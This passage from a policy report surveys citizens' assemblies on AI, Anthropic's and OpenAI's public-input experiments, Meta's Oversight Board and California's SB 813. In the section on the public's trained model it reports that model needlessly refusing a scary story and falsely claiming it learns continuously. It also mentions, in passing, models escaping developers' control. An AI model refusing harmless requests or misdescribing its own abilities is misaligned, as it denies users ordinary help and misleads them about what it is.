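This left the members one day to write and settle 20 proposals, many of which are broad. In one, they asked for protective measures and training to prepare for changes in work, which few people would oppose. Their more specific proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit whether companies and users follow ethical standards, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They proposed a label, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature, for works made by humans. They also wanted more public money for sports clubs, scouts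 and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person.

The organizers published no vote counts, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals had the most support and which barely passed. In an exit survey, 39 members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, so few of them can have disliked it as a whole. But the rating is little help in judging how many had doubts about the tax.

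One proposal calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL convened the assembly, and an EPFL professor gave talks on both of the first two days. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted to fund public research without prompting. In the earlier survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, the result would have been easier to trust if the convener had no stake in research funding.

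Policymakers are free to ignore the report, and no authority appears to have been required to respond to it. The report describes the proposals as a basis for further academic and political discussion and mentions no promise of a reply from the federal government or the cantons. The EPFL AI Center's web page *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the report a "compass" for policymakers.

### A county asks about its own use of AI

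Snohomish County, in the Seattle metropolitan area, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to use an assembly to help write rules for the county government's own use of AI, according to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, the Herald. Public broadcasters reported that employees of nearby cities were using ChatGPT to write speeches, draft policy and answer residents' emails. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) credits this reporting with helping to prompt the assembly, although the main articles appeared about a month after the vote.

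Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, organized the assembly. It mailed 15,000 letters to addresses from voter and tax records, as Barrett and Greene report in *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.

Civic Genius selected 40 residents, but only 32 came on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations. Some accounts, including New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, nevertheless say that 40 deliberated. More than a quarter of the intended panel was missing when it voted, which could have changed its make-up, since dropout rates usually differ between groups.

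Five foundations paid for the project. Each member received US$500 for about 40 hours over three weekends (roughly $12.50 an hour), and the organizers provided childcare. The stipends for 29 people come to $14,500, but the organizers do not appear to have published the total cost, which would also include the mailing and eight facilitators.

The members heard from technology and law professors, people from AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, which surprised and annoyed some of them. The list included Microsoft's Copilot assistant, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. In one role-play, a member reported a heart attack to an automated operator that did not recognise how serious it was.

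No county employee spoke to the assembly, so its members could not question the people they had to write rules for. The county executive kept staff away to protect the independence of the process, according to a spokesperson. Nate Nehring, a council member who had sponsored the assembly, had suggested sending people from the IT department. Had staff spoken, the organizers could have guarded against official pressure by controlling the agenda and also inviting critics.

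Some members also objected to the limits of the question. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and opposes AI, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centers, but the facilitators kept returning to the county's own use of AI. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them to the final report as an appendix. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended the focus on the question the council wanted answered. The narrow question probably made the recommendations easier to use. But counties usually have some say over where companies can build data centers, so the council may have had some power over them.

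### One vote short

Each recommendation needed support from at least 80% of the members in an anonymous vote. With 29 people voting, that meant 24 votes, so six members could block one. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals.

One failed proposal would have told the county to use AI as a tool for its employees, not to replace a whole department or type of job. It received 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29, one short of the threshold. Rhodes opposes AI, but she said the county could not justify paying for both an AI system and every employee whose work it did. The final report lists proposals that won between 50% and 80% as having "broad support", so the council can still consider this one. The Swiss organizers gave policymakers no comparable information.

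Only one recommendation was unanimous. It says that the county should use AI only when AI is the best solution, taking into account such things as the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy. That was probably easy to support because the county would decide what counts as best. Other recommendations give officials less room:

- Employees should disclose when they use AI to answer a resident's email.
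- An AI system that communicates with residents should identify itself immediately and in plain language.
- Humans should always make the final decision.
- If an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee should check it by hand and offer a way to appeal.
- Residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks.

The members also debated how often an AI system could be wrong before the county had to stop using it. One group proposed a limit of 15%, while others wanted one closer to 5%. Under either limit, a clumsy translation would count the same as a misjudged emergency call. The assembly partly addressed this by recommending that the county classify its systems by risk and audit the riskier ones on a different schedule.

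A new human oversight board would do the classifying and plan the audits. It would include independent technical experts, residents and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, argued that such a board would be needed for problems that arose after the assembly ended. The board would be a small local version of the mixed commissions others propose for whole countries, although its county employees would be judging their own administration. Youngblood has described the recommendations as fairly easy to implement because they don't require a new department. That is true of the disclosure rules, but a board that audits every system would need staff and money.

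### The council's response

According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the council promised in advance to formally receive the recommendations. In January 2026 the Herald also expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt and why. This was a firmer arrangement than the Swiss or Canadian assemblies had, but the council did not have to adopt any of the proposals.

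Members of the assembly were due to present their report on 8 July 2026. A few days later, Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported that the council had recognized their work. Jared Mead, who had sponsored the assembly with Nehring, told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. By early December, no news outlet seems to have reported a council vote on any of the 35 recommendations. The council may need more than five months to draft rules and hold public hearings, but it could publish a list of planned actions much sooner.

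### Ireland's jury on AI in health care

In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people chosen to represent the population considered AI in health care between September and December 2024. The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI) organized it, according to the Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. The jury made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI in health care should work alongside people and never replace them. The Snohomish assembly narrowly failed to agree on a weaker version of that principle for county jobs.

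The jurors wanted a regulator, established by law, to set standards for organizations that use AI in health care. It would handle licensing, monitor how these organizations managed data, publish reports on compliance and impose penalties. A separate independent commissioner would tell the public how health services used AI, take complaints and look for ways to strengthen compliance. Canada's third assembly had also wanted an ombudsperson outside the regulator.

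The jury also asked for contingency plans in case an AI system fails. A hospital that relies on a program to read scans, for example, needs another way to read them when the program stops working.

The jurors made their case in an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise. They had some access to the health service because its chief clinical information officer, Richard Greene, sat on the panel that oversaw the jury. He welcomed the jury's emphasis on keeping health care centred on people, but this was not a commitment to create a regulator.

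### The call for a national assembly

A committee of the Irish parliament has since proposed a much larger exercise. The first interim report of the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence included a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics among its 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the call in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. In Fine Gael's statement *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI would transform every sector of the economy and that earlier assemblies had created "real momentum for action". Fine Gael is his party and part of the governing coalition. The committee can only recommend an assembly, so the government and parliament must decide whether to hold one.

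The request carries unusual weight in Ireland because earlier assemblies there led to constitutional change. In 2013 a convention of 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The public made the final decision in both cases, which largely answers Lafont's worry about blind deference. But in March 2024 voters rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care that came from an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed some of the assembly's wording.

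Changing the law on marriage and abortion required amending Ireland's constitution, so the government had to hold referendums. Most AI rules don't require a constitutional change, and European Union law already sets many of them. An AI assembly's report would therefore probably go to ministers, who could accept parts of it and drop the rest.

The breadth of the question would also matter. Geoghegan's version of the proposal covers AI, digitalization and technology. The Swiss members had a similarly broad subject and spent much of their four days deciding what to discuss, whereas the Irish health jury could concentrate on hospitals and patients.

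### Stakeholders in Edinburgh

In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day stakeholder assembly on AI. Its 99 participants came from central and local government, the National Health Service (NHS), finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, according to the university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Expert briefings and organized discussion made the event more structured than an ordinary stakeholder meeting. But most of the participants had a professional connection to the subject, and the organizers did not choose them by lottery. Although the event had more than twice as many participants as the Swiss assembly, it was much weaker evidence of what the public would conclude.

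The event's strength was the participants' professional knowledge. They called for a legal requirement that private companies show a public benefit before getting access to NHS Scotland's data. The event's report also includes a request for the UK government to clarify who is legally responsible when a clinical decision based on AI harms a patient. People who manage health data or treat patients are likely to notice such gaps, and some may be able to act on the answers at work.

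They can also have more to gain. The event's report recommends long-term funding that matches the importance of the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts. The university convened the discussion and would benefit from this funding, although, as with EPFL, that doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

The report's main recommendation to the UK government is a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, so the organizers evidently did not see their own event as a substitute for one.

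### Why frontier AI was mostly missing

None of the reported recommendations from Ireland, Switzerland or Snohomish County deals directly with the most serious risks of frontier AI, such as a developer losing control of a model or someone using a model to help build a biological weapon. Assembly members were most detailed about situations they could easily picture, such as an automated phone call or a disputed decision about a resident.

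In Ireland and Snohomish County, each assembly's subject largely explains this. A county can decide which AI tools to buy and how its employees use them, but it has little power over how a company trains a model. The health jury's regulator would oversee only AI in health care, and a model can be dangerous even if it is never used there.

The Swiss members had more freedom, and the Swiss public was worried about AI. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Yet none of the members' 20 proposals calls for safety tests on the most capable models or for limits on their development. The members came closest in the preamble to their report, where they described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and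 asked for limits on its ability to make decisions autonomously.

The members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about models that foreign companies build. They also dropped one of their eight original issues as a separate topic, and the published report does not name it. But the programme is at least as likely an explanation. The report's summary of the talks mentions the history of AI, its resources, open models, data security and regulation, but no session on loss of control or on how developers test for dangerous abilities. Without a briefing on either subject, 40 people with one day to write their proposals were unlikely to produce a detailed policy on it.

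## Public input and oversight arranged by the companies themselves

The company that develops an AI model decides how the model behaves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public to help with such decisions. The assemblies in Switzerland, Ireland and Snohomish County had no comparable access to a developer. But in each company's project, the company chose the question and controlled what happened to the answer. Meta also pays for an outside board that can overrule it on individual posts.

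### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution it was using to train its Claude models, and the company thought this gave its developers too large a role in choosing values. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in full. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post of the same title lists the judgment calls the researchers made, which is unusually candid for a company.

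The experiment relied on a training method called Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers collect many of these picks and train the chatbot to produce the kind of answer that gets picked. Human raters still judge which answers are helpful, but the written principles replace their judgments about harm. The public can therefore change which answers get picked by changing the list of principles.

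A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people who didn't follow AI, because participants in their pilots had been confused and sent in off-topic statements. To pass, people had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. The researchers thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the screening required more than having heard of it. A citizens' assembly instead teaches its members about the subject, which costs far more but doesn't exclude anyone for knowing too little.

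The participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people submit statements of up to 140 characters. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, the software shows the statements semi-randomly to other participants, who vote by choosing agree, disagree or pass. Participants in this experiment had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or 38 per person, although the published average is 34.

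Participants did not discuss anything with one another, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll in which the respondents write the questions than to a citizens' assembly. Huang and colleagues accept that discussion might have produced more considered views.

The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements that training on a constitution could not implement. One statement of this last kind would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Excluding such statements was sensible for a training experiment, but it meant participants could influence how the model talked without having a say in who could use it or whether the company should release it.

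### How Polis rewards agreement across groups

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they voted, because choosing statements by overall popularity alone could let a large group of like-minded people outvote a smaller one. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and a clustering program divides the map. Here it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants.

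Each statement then gets a score. For every group, Polis takes the number of people who agreed plus 1, divides it by the number who voted plus 2, and multiplies the results together:

score = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × …

A is the number of people in the group who agreed, and V is the number who voted. The extra 1 and 2 set a group's estimate at one half when nobody in it has voted, and keep a few votes from producing an extreme result. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score lets even one small group block a statement by uniting against it.

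Suppose one group has 100 members, the other has 50, and everyone votes. A statement with 80 supporters in the large group and 30 in the small one scores 81/102 × 31/52, or about 0.47. A second statement, with 70 and 40 supporters, scores about 0.55. Both have 110 supporters, but the second has more support in the small group, where a lower share of members supported the first.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives a general proof that, for a fixed total number of supporters, the score is highest when the two groups supply equal numbers of supporters, or as near to that as their sizes allow, rather than when they support a statement at equal rates. The table applies this to the same two groups and adds a simpler rule, used by the rival platform Remesh, which scores a statement by its lowest rate of support in any group.

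| Supporters in the group of 100 | Supporters in the group of 50 | Polis score | Lowest rate of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 0.47 | 60% |
| 73 | 37 | 0.53 | 73% |
| 70 | 40 | 0.55 | 70% |
| 60 | 50 | 0.59 | 60% |

Polis ranks the last statement highest, which everyone in the small group and 60% of the large group support. Remesh's rule ranks highest the one with nearly equal rates of support in the two groups. A designer who wants strong protection for minorities could defend the Polis score, but few participants would guess that it works this way.

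Blair and colleagues object more strongly to using a single division of voters into groups. People who agree about free speech may disagree about religion, and two clusters can't capture both. They propose testing each statement against many divisions. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, split the voters into those who agreed with it and those who didn't, and check how much support the statement being scored has on both sides. They then average the results. Their measures also held up better when many votes were missing. That matters for Polis, because a person who casts 38 votes covers at most 14% of 275 statements.

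### From votes to 75 principles

The researchers still had to choose a minimum score for including a statement. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the public's best-scoring statements until they also had 95, because they didn't know whether the training method would work with a much longer document. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the length of Anthropic's existing constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

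The cut-off was a score of 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups. Statements received too few votes for all of them to be placed reliably above or below it. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have averaged 139 votes, with perhaps 50 from the smaller group. For 85% agreement among 50 voters, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so chance probably decided whether some statements were included.

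The team then merged statements that expressed the same idea, combining three about racism and sexism, for example, into one principle. Keeping the repeats would have given popular ideas more weight in training, and Anthropic says it isn't sure it made the right choice. Its own constitution does contain repetition, using the word "harmless" six times. Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

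The result was 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints alongside the company's 58. The researchers estimated that about half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

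Some of the overlap may have come from the researchers. They had started the process with 21 example statements to show participants what a useful one looked like, and seven of these were inspired by Anthropic's constitution. The researchers thought it unlikely that the examples made a material difference. But at least nine of the 75 final principles repeat or absorb one of the examples, including five of the seven inspired by the constitution. It is hard to know how much the examples mattered, because many people would probably have suggested on their own that a chatbot shouldn't be racist or endorse torture.

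The lists differ most on the risks of advanced AI. The last 15 of Anthropic's principles mostly concern threats to humanity and whether an AI system appears to seek power, self-preservation or its own identity. The public's list addresses these risks in a few lines, such as a preference for responses least likely to "control, rule, or lead humans". The participants, like the members of the Swiss assembly, received no briefing on these risks.

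Several of the public's principles are too vague to constrain a developer. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the "most acceptable" one. The score partly explains this vagueness, since nearly everyone can agree with such statements. The constitution also doesn't address questions on which the two groups disagreed. The researchers left out a proposed statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither won enough support in both groups.

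A statement needed strong support in both groups, which protected the smaller one. This made the process more demanding than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests in describing it as a kind of majority rule. But the argument for giving the public a say in alignment starts from the fact that people disagree about values, and a method that keeps only what they agree on leaves the developer to settle those disagreements. The researchers also gave no guidance on what the model should do when two principles conflict.

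### How the public's model behaved

Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public's principles and one on its own. It kept everything else the same, including the data and settings, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the principles. The table gives the main results from Huang and colleagues.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
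| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better response. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The company's 2023 post reported no significant difference between the models on either rating. The later paper describes the gap in harmlessness, which is very small in practice, as just statistically significant.

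On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was greater for disability than for most other categories, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. In its post, the company called the overall difference clear but small.

Surprisingly, on a test of political opinions, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that resembled the American public's opinions less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to take a political position. The participants may have wanted the model to do this, since people can want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their opinions.

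Some answers show how literally training can apply a principle. The public had asked for the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on the public's list refused to tell a frightening story, while the other model told one. The list also favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model said that it learned continuously and grew smarter with more data. The other model correctly said that it did not learn from its conversations. Participants had repeatedly voted for honesty and would probably not have wanted the public's model to give this answer, but they never saw how their principles affected the model. In an assembly, they could have read sample answers and revised the principles.

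The public's principles also improved some answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to give a view.

None of the tests measured directly whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. An early version answered "hey" by apologizing for its previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training.

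The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a developer can train a model on rules from the public without greatly reducing its abilities, but much weaker evidence that the model will do what the public meant. The team that ran the experiment was unsure whether it could have trained the models without working very closely with the people who invented the method. A public body that wanted to repeat the experiment would probably need a developer's cooperation, or a legal power to require it.

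### What the companies did next

Participants read on screen that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Their part was small. In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The model it had trained on the public's full list of principles appears to have remained a research project.

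In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, says a small internal team wrote it with input from a few outside experts and the model itself, but not from users. The new text mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas the old one listed separate rules. Votes on 140-character statements would be a poor way to write such a document, though a panel could read a draft and propose changes.

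Anthropic can reach enough people. In one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. But the interviews were research into users' habits and wishes, and gave nobody a vote on the constitution. Landemore, who wants the AI companies to run a worldwide consultation, concludes that Anthropic has shown the method works and lacks only the will to use it. The 2023 results are weaker evidence that the method works than she suggests.

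OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each for outside teams to design experiments in setting rules for AI democratically, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. The questions included when a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should discuss public figures. OpenAI said that the results would not bind it, at least for now, and that the programme should complement government regulation, not replace it.

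OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, learned, including some difficulties with consulting the public online. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. One team looked for support across political parties, and each guideline it produced with American participants was supported by over 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But every session also included a few people who thought it wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, so a guideline with broad support across political groups can still override some participants' objections.

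OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. In August 2025 it published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Participants therefore judged actual answers rather than abstract principles, which avoids one weakness of the Anthropic experiment. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

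People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the 80% is only a rough measure of support for the Model Spec, because the company's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document.

Researchers and another AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. There may be good reasons to reject a popular change. For example, the reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could help people manipulate others on a large scale, a danger that someone ranking single answers has no reason to think about. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so participants couldn't say whether OpenAI had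 understood them correctly.

OpenAI has continued this research. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released a set of contested prompts with criteria that members of the public helped write, so that others can see why people preferred an answer as well as which one they chose. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI lists this kind of work among the feedback mechanisms it is investing in. Landemore, who advised the 2023 grant programme, thinks the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

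Meta's Community Forums involved more deliberation than either company's surveys. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which later worked on Taiwan's assembly, helped run the event. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024 on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Topics included how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long a company should keep their data. These forums show that a company can organize deliberation across many countries, but Landemore describes them as one-off pilots that measured sentiment.

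As of December 2026, no developer appears to have let the public write or approve all the rules for a model it sells.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has accepted a stronger limit on its power in social media. In 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, announced a board of outside experts to review its decisions about users' posts. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company thought executives should not make such important decisions on their own. The Oversight Board (2026) says it selected its first cases in October 2020 and had 20 members in July 2026.

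The Board has two main powers. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and the company has agreed to obey. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which the company may reject but must answer publicly. Even this weaker power is more than Canada's assemblies had, since nobody had to answer them.

Some of the Board's protections resemble those of an independent commission. Meta cannot dismiss members for decisions it dislikes, according to the Oversight Board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits new ones itself. The money passes through an independent trust, so Meta doesn't pay the members directly.

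However, Meta is the trust's only contributor, and had put in more than $200 million by April 2025, TheWrap reported. Politicians also could not easily punish members of the Danish Board of Technology for a report, but that board closed when parliament stopped its grant. In 2026 GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, summarizing reporting by the technology site Engadget, described "dwindling investment" in the Oversight Board. Around the same time or later, Meta promised additional funding, which the Oversight Board welcomed, but the company can reconsider its funding whenever a commitment runs out.

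Meta seems to obey the Board's binding decisions. In one recent case, it removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then restored it when the Board overturned the removal. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether Meta follows the Board's recommendations. A Board committee tracks Meta's response to each one and publishes an assessment. This is better than leaving Meta to assess itself, although the Board also has an interest in appearing influential.

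The Board's most famous case shows how it can hold a company to its own rules. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board upheld the suspension but said the company could not leave it open-ended, because its rules did not include indefinite suspension as a penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would cut fact-checking and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Fortune (2025) interpreted a series of changes at the company as an attempt to repair relations with the incoming Trump administration. The Board, which could order Meta to restore individual posts, had no vote on the new policies and could not stop them. GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* and TheWrap reported that in April the Board criticized the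 company for acting hastily, asked it to assess the harm the changes might do, and requested a public update every six months.

### Would a similar board work for AI?

Several members of the Board think AI companies need a similar body. After Anthropic published its new constitution, the Board released a long analysis in which Suzanne Nossel, one of its members, argued that Claude needed the kind of oversight the Board gives Meta. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that she denied pitching the Board to Anthropic directly, but said that AI companies face many of the "same dilemmas" as social media platforms. Both kinds of company write rules about speech, apply them to huge numbers of cases and make mistakes that users have little chance to challenge.

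In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board argues more broadly for a layer of oversight that is independent of both. Companies drop their promises when competition makes them hard to keep. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a central commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Its chief scientist said that such a promise no longer made sense for one company if its competitors were "blazing ahead". Governments, meanwhile, can use regulation to punish or censor.

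The article is frank about the Board's faults, and its proposals for AI would correct several of them:

- The oversight body would choose its own members from open nominations, and they would include engineers and people who had experienced harm, as well as lawyers.
- An industry-wide fund would pay for it, so that no single company could cut off the money.
- It would have binding powers, and it would look for emerging risks without waiting for someone to complain.
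- It would publish what companies did about its decisions, in several languages and in a form that investors and regulators could use.

Critics reply that a company which creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may examine. Meta's treatment of the Board supports this criticism. The Board has taken formal steps towards working with other companies, but by the spring of 2026 Meta had declined to let it proceed. Supporters could fairly answer that Meta's users are better off with a limited right of appeal than with none while legislatures decide what to do. That is a good reason for a company to set up a board, but it does not justify legislatures treating the matter as settled.

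A board for chatbots would also need a different format from Meta's. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post, but a chatbot's answer is usually private, and the user may have acted on it long before a board could rule. To correct a wrong refusal, the developer has to retrain the model or change its instructions, which may alter its answers to thousands of other questions. A ruling would therefore have to address the general rule, and Meta's Board can only advise on general rules.

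Oversight boards set up by companies are least suited to the most serious risks of frontier AI. If a company releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, no later decision by a board can undo the harm. To prevent it, the board would have to see the test results before the release and be able to delay it. A company could grant those powers by contract, but it would be free to negotiate narrower ones when the contract expired, and a competitor could refuse to sign one.

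A voluntary board could be more useful in disputes about speech and access. It could hear appeals from users whose accounts a company had closed, or review a pattern of refusals on a political subject. It could also require a company to publicly defend changes to its model's constitution before they took effect. No frontier developer appears to have offered outsiders binding power over such changes, which would give them more influence over a model than Meta's Board has over Meta's policies.

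## California's attempt to create an AI safety commission

For most of 2026, California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) would have created a state commission to oversee the organizations that test AI systems. The bill's author removed the commission on 24 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rest of the bill on 9 September. Under the law, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private or non-profit auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI. A developer can still release a model without hiring an IVO, so the law shares a weakness with company oversight boards, since both depend on companies to volunteer.

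Some published accounts of SB 813 are misleading. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, prints the final law below a summary that still includes the commission. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are compulsory, but the final text expressly rules that out.

### Private certifiers and a shield from lawsuits

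SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, replaced its text with a proposal sponsored by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects every version of the bill and many of the legislature's analyses.

In the 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate one or more private organizations for three years at a time. Each applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing developers and for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The Attorney General could accept or reject a plan but not change it. A designated organization would certify models that met its requirements and withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting them.

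Developers would have wanted a certificate because it protected them from lawsuits. If a certified model injured someone, the defendant would not have been liable unless it had acted intentionally. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have held either the company or the developer liable.

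The staff also warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Fathom instead predicted a "race to the top" in which companies with a good certificate gain a competitive advantage. The outcome would depend on why developers wanted certificates. If customers could tell a strict certifier from a lax one, developers would have a reason to pay for the strict one. But a developer that mainly wanted protection in court would look for the easiest certificate to get, since every certificate gave the same protection. The staff's prediction was therefore more plausible for this version of the bill.

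Several consumer and technology groups also doubted that any organization in the United States, except perhaps Fathom itself, could meet the bill's qualifications for certifiers.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced evidence that it hadn't. The Senate Appropriations Committee nevertheless held the bill in May, and it did not move again until the following January.

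### The first version of the commission

When McNerney revived the bill on 5 January 2026, he dropped the presumption and gave the Attorney General's role in it to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The governor would choose six of the commission's eight members, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency services director would hold the other two seats.

This version had strict rules on independence. Members could not work for a developer or deployer of AI during their term, own shares in an AI company except through a fund, or take a job with an IVO for a year after leaving. They could serve at most two four-year terms, and the authority that appointed them could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

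The membership rules might have been too strict to work. The bill counted anyone who put an AI system into use in California as a deployer. Read literally, that included a university with a chatbot on its website, even though one seat was for a representative of educational and research institutions. Members would also have received only $100 per day of work, so most would have needed another job.

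The commission would have designated IVOs, revoked their designations, compared their standards and advised the governor and legislature. It could not have stopped a company from releasing a model. Each IVO would have proposed its own definition of an acceptable level of risk in its plan, and the commission, like the Attorney General in the 2025 version, could not have changed the plan. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom compares this arrangement to accounting, where a private board writes the standards that American companies use in their financial reports. But the law requires large public companies to follow those standards and have their accounts audited, while SB 813 did not require developers to seek certification.

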